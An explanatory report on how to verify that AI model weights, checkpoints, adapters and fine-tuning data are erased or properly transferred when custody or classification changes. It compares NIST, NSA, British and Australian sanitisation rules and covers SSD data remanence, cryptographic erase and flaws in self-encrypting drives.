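# Verifying the erasure and transfer of AI model weights and training data when custody or classification changes

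## What has to be erased when a model changes hands or classification?

A trained AI model is stored as a set of computer files. When those files pass to a new holder, or when the machine that stores them moves between an unclassified network and a secret one, someone has to verify that no data was left behind or carried along that shouldn't have been. Companies that license models to customers have this problem, as do cloud providers that host other firms' models and government agencies that run commercial models on their own networks.

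Governments classify information by the harm its disclosure would do (the United States uses confidential, secret and top secret), and a computer that handles secret information generally counts as secret too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines sanitisation as any process that makes recovering the target data from a medium infeasible for a given level of effort. It recognises three methods, which are clear, purge and destroy, in increasing order of resistance to recovery. NIST wrote these rules for storage media, and models raise further difficulties because they can contain sensitive information and because training and running them at scale produces many copies.

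### The files, and some tools for checking them

The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and compatible software can run it. The American research organisation RAND (2024) built its study of AI security around the weights for this reason. Someone who steals them avoids the enormous investment in data, chips and research needed to train a frontier model (GPT-4's training reportedly cost $78 million). To abuse them, the thief needs only the computing power to run them and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief might work out from the weights.

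A checkpoint is a saved state of the model. Engineers write checkpoints during training so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash. A checkpoint meant for resuming training holds the optimiser state as well as the weights. The optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts the weights after each batch of data, and its state is the set of running averages it keeps for every parameter (learned number). According to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a paper on checkpointing systems, training cannot successfully restart without the optimiser state, which accounts for most of a checkpoint's size.

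Customers often adapt a model to their own work by training it on fine-tuning data, such as case files or intelligence reports. They may train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model, and leave the original weights unchanged. For a government agency, the fine-tuning data may well be the only secret part, since any paying customer can use the underlying model.

A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length number that a program computes from an entire file. One definition under NIST's *hash function* entry compares it to the file's fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly construct two different files with the same hash, so two parties whose hashes match can be confident that they hold the same file. A hash identifies only the exact bytes, so if an engineer rounds the weights from 16 bits to 8, the hash changes completely even though the model behaves much as before.

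An encryption key is the secret value that turns scrambled data back into readable data. Destroying every copy of the key makes the data unreadable, even though the scrambled data stays on the drive.

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which software and configuration it is running. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that wants to run its model on customers' devices without letting the customers inspect it. The manufacturer's server releases the model, or the key to an encrypted model already on the device, only after checking the device's attestation.

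An air gap separates two systems that have no physical connection, so data crosses only when a person moves it. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) gives the example of a person carrying a disk across a room from one computer to another. If the two computers operate at different security levels, moving the data this way may amount to upgrading or downgrading it.

### How much there is to erase

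Take a model with one trillion parameters. At 2 bytes each, the weights come to 2 terabytes (TB). Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, set out what training adds under the usual mixed-precision method, in which the chips compute with 16-bit numbers while the optimiser works from more exact 32-bit ones. The optimiser keeps a 4-byte master copy of every weight and two 4-byte running averages, so a full checkpoint takes

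1 trillion × (2 + 4 + 4 + 4) bytes = 14 TB.

Fifty such checkpoints fill 700 TB. *LLMTailor* (2026), which describes a tool for making checkpoints smaller, gives the same ratio, seven times the size of the 16-bit model, as a minimum.

Fifty is an assumption, but a reasonable one. Han and colleagues report that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training Llama 3, nearly eight a day. At that rate, a team that saved once a day would hardly make progress. A team that saved every hour would write about 1,300 checkpoints in those 54 days and would presumably delete most of them along the way, but ordinary deletion only marks the space as free for reuse.

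A checkpoint is stored as many files, because the training software splits the state across the chips and each chip writes its own piece. A run on 2,000 chips might leave 2,000 pieces of about 7 gigabytes (GB) each. Some systems then compress them. *BitSnap* (2025) reports shrinking the weights sixteenfold and the optimiser state by half, which would reduce this 14 TB checkpoint to about 6 TB. Anyone searching a storage system for the model therefore has to know how it was split and whether it was compressed.

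*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a real model with 400 billion parameters. The same per-parameter figures would give it 0.8 TB of weights and 5.6 TB of training state. Its developers let anyone download the checkpoints, so erasing it would serve no purpose. As RAND notes, securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

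Models also come in much smaller forms. Quantisation, which rounds each weight to fewer bits, shrinks the trillion-parameter model to 500 GB at 4 bits per weight, small enough for a portable drive. Adapters are smaller still. A common kind stores the change to a large square table of weights as two thin strips of numbers. If the table is 16,384 numbers wide and each strip is 16 wide, the adapter has 1/512 as many numbers as the table. At that ratio, an adapter for the whole model takes about 4 GB and fits on a cheap USB stick.

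RAND considers the size of frontier models an advantage for defenders, because copying terabytes is easier to notice or prevent. That argument is fair for a full checkpoint, but it is much weaker for a quantised copy and hardly applies to an adapter, even though the adapter may be the part trained on secret documents.

### Where copies arise

RAND considers five environments in which a developer must protect a model: training, research on the trained model, internal use, the public service customers use over the internet, and on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model on its own machines. Ordinary work in each environment produces copies.

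| Copy | How it comes about | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Replica | The operator loads one model onto many servers to share the traffic | Full weights |
| Cache | Software keeps a copy close at hand to save loading time | Some or all of the weights, sometimes recent prompts |
| Backup | A scheduled job copies whole disks, often to another site | Whatever was on the disk at the time |
| Snapshot | A storage system preserves the state of a disk at one moment | The same, including files that users have since deleted |
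| Quantised version | Engineers shrink the weights to run on cheaper hardware | Nearly the same model under a different hash |
| Distilled version | Engineers train a smaller model to imitate the larger one | None of the original numbers, but much of the behaviour |
| Log | The service records prompts and answers for debugging | Users' text and anything the model repeated |
| Retrieval index | Developers store documents for the model to look up as it answers | The documents themselves, or passages from them |
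| Engineer's machine | Someone downloads a checkpoint to test something | Potentially any of the above |

Memory inside accelerators and servers can also hold data, but that is a hardware issue, separate from stray files. An owner may also want to treat some items in the table differently from others. A log or retrieval index contains no weights, so even a thorough search for weights would miss it, yet it could hold the most sensitive text in the system. Whether a distilled model counts as a copy depends on the contract or classification guide, and a search for matching files will not find it.

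RAND lists surplus copies as one way attackers get around an organisation's main defences. Some copies are deliberate, such as backups and researchers' local copies, but the security team does not know about them or has not protected them properly. Others are kept by accident, such as checkpoints left over from training or a copy that a researcher meant to keep only briefly. RAND's examples involve ordinary data but apply readily to models. Uber kept backups of user databases in a less secure environment, and attackers exploited them. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data, including backups of employees' workstations.

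Keeping fewer copies and tracking where they are would make erasure easier. RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. A separate RAND list of controls includes keeping a central inventory of production models, storing weights on servers and never on local devices, and backing up the weights regularly. Backups protect against loss, but each one is another copy to erase later.

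*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, joint guidance from government agencies, recommends backup storage that nobody can alter, where a system's requirements call for it. It also recommends planning for irretrievable deletion of models and keys "without any retention or remnants". These recommendations are in tension, and an operator can follow both only by keeping the weights out of the unalterable store or encrypting them before they go in, so that destroying the key later serves as deletion.

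### Four situations

What needs checking depends on which way the model or machine is moving. The examples below are invented, except where they name an organisation.

Suppose an agency licenses a commercial model for use on a secret network, much as Los Alamos National Laboratory took in weights from OpenAI. A technician copies the weights onto a drive and carries it across the air gap. The agency first needs to know whether these are the weights the developer sent, which it can check with a hash, and whether anything harmful came with them. But once the drive has been attached to a secret machine, the technician cannot simply carry it back out.

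In the second case, the classification changes but nothing moves. A contractor has been running an unclassified model on a cluster of servers, and on the first of the month the cluster joins a secret project. The existing files stay the same, but the nightly backup job still copies every disk to an unclassified site, and those copies now include secret prompts, logs and perhaps a new adapter. Backups from before the change may be harmless. The contractor needs a reliable record of what the system copied, and when, more than it needs a wipe.

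Moving material to a lower classification level causes the most anxiety. Suppose an agency has trained an adapter on secret reports and wants to give it to an unclassified partner. It also has a faulty drive from the same server, which the manufacturer wants back under warranty. Both have to be downgraded from secret, but almost nothing the agency does to make sure the drive is safe to release will help with the adapter.

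Finally, weights may have to be erased when a contract ends. A hospital group, for example, may have run a developer's weights on its own servers for three years under a licence that now obliges it to give them up. Even if no classified information is involved, the hospital group has custody of the hardware, so the developer has only the group's word that the weights are gone. More than one company can hold the weights even under a very restrictive arrangement. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said in October 2023 that it distributed its unreleased weights to nobody outside the company except its technology partner Microsoft.

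### Three questions

People who ask whether a model is "gone" or "clean" may be asking whether a storage medium is empty, whether the model contains information it should not, or whether another copy exists.

In a hypothetical case, a defence contractor licenses a model, fine-tunes it on secret documents and runs it on one server. When the contract ends, the contractor overwrites every drive in the server, and an inspector reads the drives back and correctly finds only zeros. The wipe does not affect the adapter, which the contractor had already sent to the developer, as the contract required. With the right prompt, the adapted model recites paragraphs from the secret documents. An engineer had also put a quantised version on a workstation half a year earlier to track down a bug. That version appears on no inventory, and the inspector never saw the workstation.

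The answers are also independent in the other direction. If the contractor finds the workstation and destroys it, the developer's adapted model can still reproduce the documents. If the adapter had contained nothing secret, the inspector would still have to check the drives, which might hold the fine-tuning data in plain text.

The kind of evidence also differs. An inspector can read a drive directly, within the limits of what the drive allows. A model can also be examined, but someone has to think of the right prompt, and a thousand prompts that reveal nothing secret do not show that the next one will reveal nothing. For further copies, the inspector has only records, logs and people's recollections of what they did with the files.

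Leaks show that erasing every copy a developer holds can fall far short of erasing the model. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing the leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Even if either company had wiped all its drives the next day and documented the process perfectly, outsiders would still have had the weights.

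## What do the rules for classified systems require?

Government rules for erasing drives, which long predate AI model weights, differ most on what an owner may do with a drive after a successful wipe. A US civilian agency can often erase a drive and sell it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) would grind the drive up or burn it. In Australia, a flash drive classified as secret keeps that classification even after a flawless wipe.

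The word "sanitised" does not reliably describe a drive's condition, because agencies define it differently. Under NIST's definition, a sanitised drive may still work and may go to a new owner. NSA uses the word for a process that leaves the device inoperable. GCSB's *Media and IT Equipment Sanitisation*, part of the New Zealand government's security manual, adds that sanitising a drive does not automatically change its classification. Anyone who receives a drive labelled "sanitised" therefore needs to know whose rules the previous owner followed.

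### NIST's guidelines

US civilian agencies follow *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), as do many companies that are not required to. NIST published it in September 2025 as Special Publication 800-88 Revision 2, replacing the 2014 edition.

To clear a drive, a technician overwrites every location that ordinary read and write commands can reach, or resets the device to its factory state if it does not allow overwriting. This prevents someone from recovering the data with ordinary software. Purging uses stronger techniques, such as the drive's built-in erase commands, and is meant to prevent recovery even by a well-equipped laboratory. A purged drive can usually be reused. Destruction is meant to give the same protection, but leaves the drive unable to store anything.

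To choose a method, an organisation first rates how much harm disclosure of the data would do (US agencies use low, moderate and high). It then asks whether anyone will reuse the medium and whether the medium will leave its control. In *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, a guide to the new edition for Blancco, Connolly writes that NIST prefers purging to clearing and expects destruction when media that held highly sensitive data leave the organisation. Blancco sells erasure software, so it has little reason to overstate the need for destruction.

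Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on patient records that it rates as highly sensitive. The hospital can purge the drive and give it to another department. If the drive is due to go back to the manufacturer under warranty, the hospital has to destroy it and forgo the refund.

NIST asks for two checks after a wipe. Sanitisation verification confirms that the operation completed, and sanitisation validation confirms that the target data was effectively sanitised. A drive can pass verification but fail validation if, for example, its internal software skips a damaged region and still reports a successful erase. A technician who read only the status message would miss the failure. NIST also added guidance on when to trust a vendor's implementation of clear and purge, since most owners cannot inspect what a built-in erase command does.

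The last step is to complete a certificate of sanitisation, which records the device's make, model and serial number, the method and tool used, who did and checked the work, and where the device goes next. An auditor can use it to trace a drive from the server rack to the recycler. But it is only a signed statement about one device, usually from the organisation responsible for wiping it.

Cloud storage doesn't fit this procedure well. A company that rents a virtual disk has no access to the physical drives behind it, which the provider shares among many customers, so it can't physically destroy them. BitRaser, another erasure vendor, points out that the new edition counts virtual and cloud storage as storage media. For these cases NIST describes logical sanitisation, in which the customer erases the storage as it appears to them, for instance by overwriting the virtual disk or destroying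 its encryption key. An overwrite may not reach the old data, because many storage systems write new data to a fresh location and free the old one later. The provider may also hold replicas and snapshots. A customer who erases a 14 TB checkpoint this way has to rely on the provider's account of what happened on the drives.

NIST has also stopped giving instructions for each kind of device. For methods other than cryptographic erase, which destroys the key to encrypted data, NIST now refers readers to IEEE 2883, NSA's specifications or another standard that their organisation has approved. IEEE 2883, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sets out techniques for particular kinds of storage. A companion document, IEEE 2883.1 (IEEE, 2025), explains how to use them.

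IEEE and the NSA disagree about shredding. According to SNIA, a storage industry association, IEEE 2883 no longer approves shredding or pulverising, because a 2 mm square of disk platter can hold large amounts of recoverable data. Its approved ways to destroy a drive are melting and incineration. The NSA still accepts disintegration if the machine is on the NSA's approved list.

IEEE's worry is reasonable for models. Recent hard drives store roughly a terabit per square inch, so one face of a 2 mm square fragment would hold about 0.8 GB, a fifth of the 4 GB adapter in the earlier example. Reading it back would take a specialist laboratory, but drives are destroyed precisely to defeat such laboratories. An organisation that follows NIST can choose either standard, so whether a drive reduced to fragments counts as destroyed depends on which one it chooses.

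SNIA also treats destruction as a last resort, for drives that have failed or whose sanitisation did not pass verification. That makes sense for a company that wants to reuse expensive hardware, but NSA is less concerned with the resale value of its drives.

### Classified drives in the United States

Classified systems are national security systems. Under federal law, NIST's guidelines do not apply to such systems without the express approval of the officials who set policy for them, as Chandramouli and Hibbard note. The glossary for national security systems, which NIST reproduces, also uses slightly different terms. It lists clear, purge, damage and destruct, while NIST's guidelines list clear, purge and destroy.

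The main technical rules are in NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026), or Policy Manual 9-12. It formally binds only NSA, its military partner the Central Security Service, and their contractors, but other parts of government also rely on it. STIG Viewer's *Classified Material Destruction* (2025), a copy of a US defence inspection checklist, cites the manual for the disposal of classified drives. The checklist also cites a Defense Department manual on classified information, the federal regulation 32 CFR Part 117 and NIST's guidelines.

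Part 117, better known as the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, regulates private companies that hold classified material. It covers a company that fine-tunes a model on secret documents for the government. NSA tells government contractors to follow the guidance of the agency that oversees their industrial security, which for most defence contractors is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. A contractor that follows the NSA manual and has an incinerator therefore still needs its oversight agency to approve the procedure and the release of what remains.

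Under the manual, staff first sanitise a device using the method for its type. Someone then reviews the result and administratively declassifies the remains before staff can send them for disposal or recycling.

For flash storage, which includes solid-state drives and USB sticks, NSA allows disintegration in an approved machine or incineration above 500°C. The approved machines appear on NSA's evaluated products lists, which the agency updates quarterly. These lists may also specify other methods. The manual has no procedure for overwriting a flash drive and releasing it in working order, and it does not list destroying the encryption key as a method.

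Hard disks can also be degaussed. A degausser applies a magnetic field strong enough to scramble the recorded data, and NSA then requires staff to bend the platters. Operators have to test the degausser's field strength before each session. Identifying the drive also matters, because many hybrid drives look like ordinary hard disks but contain flash memory, which degaussing does not erase. The manual names only incineration for heat-assisted drives, a newer type that uses a laser to write data more densely.

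Ordinary working memory is the exception to the destruction requirements because it loses its contents without power. NSA accepts switching it off for at least an hour with any backup batteries removed. If it is unclear which kinds of memory a device contains, NSA suggests asking the manufacturer for a statement of volatility, which lists the parts that lose their contents when the power goes off.

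A secret drive can keep its label and stay in service on a secret network, because reusing it at the same classification doesn't release it. Overwriting it between projects is still sensible, since a secret clearance does not entitle someone to read every secret project's files, but the drive remains secret afterwards. Caution about sanitisation also affects how agencies carry data between networks. NSA (2019) limited each magnetic or solid-state device to a single data transfer, partly because sanitising the device would destroy it. NSA has since reissued that policy, but its sanitisation methods still destroy the device.

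### Britain and Australia

Britain has three classifications, OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes detailed wiping instructions for the lowest in *Secure sanitisation and disposal of storage media*. For an encrypted device, a factory reset that deletes the keys is usually enough. For an unencrypted one, the organisation overwrites all the accessible memory with a fixed value, checks the device's records for bad or remapped sectors, powers it off for at least 15 minutes and reads everything back. If all of that succeeds, the organisation can reuse or sell the device.

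If a step fails, some data may remain, and someone responsible for the risk has to decide whether that is acceptable. To dispose of a device in such cases, or one that held especially sensitive data, NCSC recommends erasing it as far as possible and then breaking it into particles of 6 mm or less. It warns that this will not protect data from "a skilled, well-funded laboratory". Some departments go further. The change log for the Department for Work and Pensions' standard, DWP (2025), records the removal of its options for reusing flash memory.

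For SECRET and above, the NCSC tells organisations to ask their usual NCSC contact for separate guidance. The UK Government's *Guidance 1.2 Working at SECRET* makes everyone who handles SECRET material personally accountable for disposing of it properly, and refers them to their security team for further technical guidance. The public instructions therefore don't settle whether a British agency may lower the classification of a SECRET flash drive after wiping it. They do tell organisations not to store SECRET data on media that previously held OFFICIAL data, even after sanitising the media.

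Australia publishes its rules for every classification level in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for media* (2026), part of the government's Information Security Manual. Up to PROTECTED, the level below SECRET, an agency can sanitise most media and then formally decide to reclassify them. At SECRET and TOP SECRET, whether sanitised media can be reclassified depends on the type of medium.

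| Medium that held secret data | NSA's route to release | Australian rule after sanitising |
|---|---|---|
| Hard disk | Degauss and bend the platters, disintegrate, or incinerate above 670°C | Stays SECRET |
| Flash drive | Disintegrate, or incinerate above 500°C | Stays SECRET |
| Working memory (DRAM, SRAM) | Remove all power for an hour | The agency may reclassify it after 10 minutes without power, a random overwrite and a read-back |
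| DVD or Blu-ray disc | Disintegrate, or incinerate above 600°C | No sanitising method; the agency destroys it |

According to the Australian Signals Directorate, even two complete overwrites can leave some blocks of a flash drive untouched, because the drive spreads writes around its memory to even out the wear and some blocks may have failed. Hard disks have hidden areas and retired sectors that ordinary overwriting misses. The technician has to reset the hidden areas and use a built-in erase command to reach the retired sectors, and a secret disk stays secret even then. Two older kinds of rewritable memory chip also stay classified after wiping, because researchers have done little work on recovering data from them. The Directorate does not assume that data on a properly wiped secret drive is unrecoverable, though it does not claim that anyone can recover it.

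TOP SECRET working memory can also keep its classification. Data that a device stored in the same place for a long time, such as an encryption key it loaded at every start, may have left lasting physical traces. This could matter for a server that keeps one model loaded for months.

In Australia, a destroyed drive can remain classified, depending on the size of its pieces. If a machine breaks up a SECRET drive, the agency must treat pieces larger than 6 mm as SECRET and pieces between 3 and 6 mm as PROTECTED, but it can treat pieces of 3 mm or less as OFFICIAL. At least one cleared person must supervise the destruction. For accountable material, which needs stricter tracking, two cleared people must supervise and then sign a destruction certificate.

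Britain and Australia also differ on whether a drive can move up a level. An Australian agency can connect an ordinary drive to a SECRET system, and the drive immediately becomes SECRET unless read-only access is guaranteed. A flash drive's classification can then be lowered only after the drive is physically destroyed.

### One flash drive under each set of rules

Suppose an agency has a 1 TB portable flash drive that holds a quantised model fine-tuned on secret reports. The project is over, and someone suggests giving the drive to a university.

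In the United States, the agency can keep using the drive on a secret network but cannot give it to the university. It could release only the drive's remains. It would first have to remove the labels, then put the drive through a disintegrator on NSA's list or burn it above 500°C. Someone with the proper authority would then declassify what was left. Encryption might have reduced the danger if a courier had lost the drive, but under the NSA manual the drive would still have to be destroyed before release.

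If the reports were instead unclassified but highly sensitive, such as files from a tax investigation, the agency could follow NIST's guidelines by purging the drive, validating the result and passing the drive to another team with a certificate. The university still would not get the drive, because the guidelines call for destroying a drive that held such files when it leaves the agency's control.

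A British official would have to ask the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) how to erase a drive classified above OFFICIAL, because the published instructions stop at that level. If the drive held only OFFICIAL data, the official could overwrite it, check for remapped sectors, power it off, read it back and give it away. Flash drives routinely remap their memory, so the check might well find remapped sectors. The official would then need someone to accept the risk, or a machine that could reduce the drive to particles of 6 mm or less.

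An Australian agency would overwrite the drive at least twice with random data and read it back. It could then reuse the drive on another system authorised for SECRET data. To release the drive, the agency would grind it into particles of 3 mm or less under a cleared person's supervision and remove any identifying labels. It would then need a formal decision before releasing the waste to the university.

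### What the rules leave open

The NSA manual, the Australian guidelines and NCSC's guidance do not mention AI models, and none of the main changes that NIST listed for its 2025 revision concerns them. This hardly matters for erasing a drive, because overwriting works the same way on model weights as on other files.

The rules that apply depend on the classification of the data on the medium. The Australian Signals Directorate, for instance, requires an agency to classify a drive at least as high as the most sensitive data on it. A drive that holds secret reports must therefore be classified as secret or higher. If the drive holds only an adapter trained on those reports, someone first has to decide whether the adapter is secret, and the rule for drives doesn't cover that decision.

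In their July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard assumed that organisations could correctly identify how sensitive their information was and where they kept it. They left that work out of scope, but warned that an organisation that skipped it "will likely lose control of some media containing sensitive data". The assumption is fair, if optimistic, for ordinary files, but even a careful organisation may not know what a fine-tuned model's weights contain.

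A late decision to classify the weights could be expensive. If a contractor treats an adapter and its checkpoints as unclassified for a year and the agency then rules that they are secret, every drive that holds them, including backups, needs a higher classification. Fifty full checkpoints of the trillion-parameter model would fill 35 hard disks of 20 TB each. Under the Australian rules, the contractor would have to keep all 35 at SECRET or destroy them, even after wiping them.

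Releasing a drive also leaves the model's classification unchanged. NSA defines administrative declassification as a risk-based decision to treat the remains of a sanitised device as unclassified, and says the term is unrelated to "declassification" in the executive order on national security information. An agency can therefore burn a drive and declassify the ash while a copy of the weights on another server remains classified.

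The rules also do not address a model that reproduces its training documents in its answers to users, as the contractor's did in the earlier example, because this can happen without anyone transferring a drive.

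## Does wiping a drive or destroying its key remove the weights?

Wiping a drive can remove the weights if the technician uses the drive's own erase command and the manufacturer built that command correctly. Deleting the files leaves the weights in place, and overwriting the files on a solid-state drive (SSD) often leaves a large part of the weights. Destroying an encryption key can take less than a second, however large the model is, but it works only if the owner encrypted the data before first writing it to the drive and no copy of the key survives.

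### Deleting and overwriting

A drive stores data in numbered blocks, typically 4 kilobytes (KB) each, and the operating system keeps an index of which blocks belong to which file. Deleting a 7 GB piece of a checkpoint changes only this index, so the weights stay on the drive until another file overwrites them. That might happen within an hour on a busy checkpoint store, but it might never happen on an old workstation.

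A technician overwrites a file by writing zeros or random data to the same numbered blocks, and a hard disk puts the new data on the same patch of magnetic surface as the old. Wei, Grupp and colleagues, in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), knew of no public demonstration of bulk data recovery from a hard disk after software had overwritten it. However, data in sectors the disk has retired can survive the overwrite.

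An SSD works differently. Its chips store data in pages of a few kilobytes, grouped into larger units (64 to 256 pages each in the chips of that period). The drive can write a single page, but writing only turns 1s into 0s, and turning them back requires erasing the whole unit. To change one page in place, the drive would have to copy out the other pages, erase the unit and write everything back. Instead, it writes the new version to an empty page elsewhere and updates an internal map so that the block number leads to the new page. The old page keeps its contents, but no block number leads to it any more.

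A technician who overwrites weights on an SSD may therefore see zeros at every block number while the old weights are still in the chips. The drive eventually erases stale pages when it needs the space. Until then, it may create more as it moves data to free up units and spread wear. Wei and colleagues created 1,000 small files on one drive, took it apart and found up to 16 stale copies of some files.

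Drives also contain more flash than their labelled capacity, 6% to 25% more in that study. On a 16 TB drive, even 6% is 960 GB that no block number points to at any given moment, nearly twice the size of the quantised trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. When units of flash wear out, the drive stops using them, but they keep whatever data they last held.

How much a residue matters depends on what it is. A stray 4 KB page of 16-bit weights contains about 2,000 numbers, too few to run a model. The same amount of fine-tuning data might contain a page of a secret report in plain text. A 4 GB adapter is small enough to survive whole in the spare flash.

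### What the San Diego team recovered

Wei and colleagues, at the University of California, San Diego, measured how much data each erasure method left behind. They filled drives with a recognisable, numbered pattern, applied the method, then took the drives apart and read the flash chips directly, bypassing the drives' internal software (firmware). Their chip reader cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler one would cost $200. They collected 12 drives, three of which connected by USB, but could not run every test on every drive because each test destroyed the drive.

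| Method | What the team could still recover |
|---|---|
| Deleting a file | 4% to 91% of the file on SSDs, 99% on a USB drive |
| Overwriting one file by a published protocol | 4% to 76% of the file on SSDs, in each protocol's worst run |
| Overwriting the free space 100 times | 79% to 87% of the deleted data on the SSD they tried |
| Overwriting the whole drive | Nothing after two passes on most drives, but 1 GB on one drive after 20 passes |
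| The drive's built-in erase command | Nothing on four of the seven drives where they could check the result |
| Degaussing the chips | Everything |

The built-in erase command was unreliable on three drives, although it should have been the safest method because the manufacturer knows where the drive stores everything. On one drive, the command reported success but erased nothing, and a computer could still open the file system. On two others, it erased only the first block unless the firmware had recently restarted, but those drives did report the failure.

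The results for single files matter most on shared storage, where a contractor that has to give up one adapter can't erase whole drives that other projects still use. None of the protocols the team tried reliably removed a single file. The team proposed having the drive write zeros over each stale page. This caused no errors on chips that store one bit per memory cell, but on chips that store two it always corrupted one other page. Most large drives today store three or more bits per cell.

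These drives are about 15 years old, so the figures are a poor guide to failure rates on current drives. In 2011 the command for erasing memory that users cannot address was still in draft, and none of the 12 drives supported it. Drive makers have since widely adopted such commands. NVMe, the interface that most data-centre SSDs now use, has a sanitise command that can erase the flash, overwrite it or destroy the drive's encryption key.

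The written guidance has also improved. Wei and colleagues complained that US government bodies disagreed about how to erase flash. NIST suggested overwriting it, while the Air Force referred owners to the manufacturer's procedure. NIST now leaves such details to outside standards. But SSDs still remap their pages, and owners still rely on the firmware that carried out a built-in erase to report whether it succeeded.

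### Destroying the key instead

Suppose a developer keeps fifty 14 TB checkpoints on shared storage and plans to get rid of them by cryptographic erase. It could protect them with three layers of keys:

1. For each checkpoint, the software generates a random 256-bit data key and encrypts every piece of the checkpoint before writing it to a drive.
2. The software encrypts the data key with a project key, stores the result next to the checkpoint and wipes the plain data key from memory.
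3. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for holding keys, encrypts the project key with a root key that never leaves the module.

To load a checkpoint, the software has the module decrypt the project key, then uses the project key to decrypt the data key and the data key to decrypt the weights.

To get rid of all fifty checkpoints, the developer destroys every copy of the 32-byte project key. Without it, all 700 TB are unreadable, including replicas, snapshots, stale flash pages and backup tapes in a distant vault, as long as they hold only encrypted data. Overwriting a 20 TB hard disk once at 250 MB a second would take about 22 hours and would leave the tapes unchanged.

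Removing just one checkpoint is harder. The developer can delete that checkpoint's encrypted data key, but a copy of the key may survive in a stale page or a backup, and anyone with the project key could decrypt that copy. To prevent this, the developer can create a new project key, re-encrypt the other 49 data keys with it and destroy the old project key. This rewrites less than 2 KB of keys, and the other 686 TB of checkpoints don't need to be re-encrypted.

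### When key destruction fails

Cryptographic erase does not work on data that the developer wrote unencrypted, even if the developer encrypted it later. If a team turns encryption on a month into a training run, the software will encrypt the new checkpoints and may encrypt the old ones too, but unencrypted pages from the first month can remain in the drive's spare flash after the team destroys the key.

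The key also has to be hard to guess, because the encrypted weights are still on the drive and an attacker can take as long as necessary. A random 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values. If the software derives the key from a password of eight lower-case letters, there are only about 209 billion possibilities, and a machine that tests a billion a second could try them all in three and a half minutes. Good software deliberately slows down guessing, which helps, but a random key is safer.

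The hardest condition to meet is that no copy of the key survives. Losing a key means losing the data, so careful operators back up their keys, and a backup can easily be kept longer than the model. Any server that has loaded the checkpoint may also have the key in memory. NIST's 2025 revision added guidelines on how to sanitise keys and on when keys managed outside the device are acceptable. An owner who keeps the keys elsewhere can destroy them without trusting the drive, but must then account for every copy in the key-management system and its backups.

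Destroying the key also does nothing about weights that someone has already decrypted and saved elsewhere, like the quantised version on the engineer's workstation.

### Self-encrypting drives

Many SSDs are self-encrypting drives, which encrypt everything they write to flash with a key the drive generated, even if the owner never sets a password. To erase the drive, the firmware only has to replace the key. Wei and colleagues had one drive that did this in under a second, but they could not confirm that the old key was gone, because encrypted flash looks like random noise whether or not a copy of the key survives.

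In *Self-encrypting deception*, Meijer and van Gastel tested how well self-encrypting drives protect their keys, using nine models from three manufacturers that together made roughly 60% of the SSDs sold between 2014 and 2018. On several models they could recover all the data without knowing the password. The Crucial MX100, for example, checked the password but did not use it to protect the key. The researchers attached a debugging device and altered the check so that the drive accepted any password. The later MX300 did use the password to protect the key, but when they set it up with Microsoft's BitLocker, it also stored copies of a master key that a string of zeros would unlock.

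These flaws affect locking more than erasure. They matter to an owner who relies on the password to protect a drive that has been lost or returned under warranty because it was faulty. An owner who can still make the drive generate a new key is less exposed, and the researchers found no fault with the randomness of the keys.

However, they also found old copies of keys, which could undermine erasure. The Samsung 840 EVO stored its keys in flash and moved them around to spread the wear. When an owner set a password, the drive wrote an encrypted version of the key. About one time in 20, it wrote this version to a different place and left the unencrypted one behind, which let the researchers recover data. They considered the risk mostly theoretical because about a week of office use overwrote the old copy. But a drive wiped for disposal is no longer in use, so if an erase command left an old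 key behind in the same way, the key might stay there for as long as the drive was in storage.

Samsung told the researchers that its drives from the 850 EVO onwards keep the keys at a fixed location. According to TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs*, Crucial released corrected firmware for all its affected drives, while Samsung updated its portable drives and told owners of EVO drives to use software encryption. Seagate told CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws, that its drives were not affected. Meijer and van Gastel recommend encrypting in software as well as on the drive. Anyone who wanted the weights would then need two keys, and the owner could destroy one of them without relying on the drive.

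### A drive that can report that its key is gone

Cloud providers by default destroy drives that leave their data centres because they don't generally trust features such as cryptographic erase, according to the Open Compute Project (OCP, 2025), an industry body through which data-centre operators share hardware designs. OCP's L.O.C.K. design is meant to give them enough confidence to reuse the drives. Microsoft developed it with Google and the drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm. In slides introducing the project, Huffman and Prewitt (2024) complain that implementations vary in quality, that auditing them is a chore and that fixes after deployment are "herculean".

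L.O.C.K. moves key handling from the drive's firmware to a separate hardware block with an open-source design. The block creates the keys that encrypt the data and passes them directly to the encryption circuit. The firmware can send a command to load a key but cannot read the key.

Every data key also depends on two secrets called epoch keys. The drive stores the soft epoch key in ordinary flash. It derives the hard epoch key from a random number in a bank of fuses, which are switches that the chip can change only once. Destroying either epoch key makes everything on the drive unreadable.

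Fuses avoid leaving old copies of the number elsewhere on the drive, because firmware cannot move a fuse's contents to spread the wear. To erase the number, the drive blows every fuse in the slot, which leaves the same pattern whatever the number was. OCP designed L.O.C.K. to defend against attackers with the resources of a state, who might steal a drive, dissect it and run their own firmware on it.

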